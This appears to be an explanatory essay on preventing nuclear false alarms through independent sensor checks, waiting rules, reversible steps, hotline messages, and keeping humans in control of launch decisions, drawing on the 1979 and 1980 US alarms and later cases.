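The most valuable check on an alarm is usually a second sensor that measures something physically different. US early warning systems compare the heat of a rocket engine with a radar track of the missile. Suppose an alarm in a crisis has a 49% chance of being real, and a second, independent sensor has the same error rates as the first. If the second sensor also raises an alarm, the chance rises to 99%. If it detects nothing, the chance falls to 4.6%. But if jamming or weather would make it miss half of real attacks, detecting nothing lowers the chance only to 33%. Operators therefore need to know whether the second sensor is working, as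 they did in 1979.

PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* finds that in three of four nuclear false alarms, the decision not to respond came when satellites showed no sign of a massive attack. After June 1980, Strategic Air Command's duty officers had new instructions to compare NORAD's display with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before sending crews to their aircraft. Russia may have less data to compare, since a December 2025 post listed in the *Blog archive* of Podvig's website says the satellite part of the country's warning system was "not in good shape".

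A minimum waiting time should be long enough for new evidence to arrive. Six minutes was enough in November 1979, and a second look at the evidence stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship in 2026. The wait on the Vincennes achieved nothing because nobody was assigned to check the altitude, so a waiting rule should name who checks what. Sometimes there is hardly any time to wait. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* describes a false report of a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon, which left Odom wondering how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". Governments can make waiting safer in advance by dispersing or protecting their forces, so that an attack could not destroy them all.

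Commanders should first take steps they can reverse, such as having bomber crews start their engines, because nobody can recall a ballistic missile. An opponent may still see a reversible step as preparation for an attack. After the 1979–80 alarms, journalists asked whether Soviet officers might react to an American alert and start a chain reaction, and a US defence official could not rule this out. Commanders should therefore prefer steps that are hard to mistake for an attack, such as moving crews to shelters or sending an unarmed drone for another image. They should also decide beforehand what will end the alert, which might have saved Strategic Air Command an extra 13 minutes on alert on 6 June.

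A hotline lets one side explain an alert before the other reacts to it. Washington and Moscow have had one since 1963, but they handled the 1979 alarm badly. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote to Carter five days later that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The United States replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable", and Moscow complained about the tone of the reply. A short message drafted in advance could say what the alarm was, which forces have moved and when they will return.

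The message also has to reach the people watching the screens. In January 1995, Russian radar detected a large research rocket launched from Norway, and the warning system apparently raised an alarm. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice probably never reached the radar's operators. An exercise that tests only the line between two capitals would not reveal this fault.

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, from October 2026, cites recent assurances from several countries but describes it as less certain that all the nuclear powers will keep humans in control. Some American writers have argued for more automation. *Out of the Loop Again* quotes Lowther and McGiffin, who suggested in 2019 that the United States might need an automated,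 AI-based response system to keep its deterrent credible. Soviet officials discussed an automatic mode for their own response system in the 1980s, but according to Podvig, the leadership did not support it and it never operated.

Even when a human makes the launch decision, AI can still produce the warning that person relies on. In June 1980, the officers were in control throughout, but they took 33 minutes to end an alarm they had disbelieved almost from the start. Podvig suggests it might have helped if their checklist had let them report that they did not trust the display and did not know why it was behaving that way. To use such an option, an officer needs direct access to the sensor data and the authority to stop the response.
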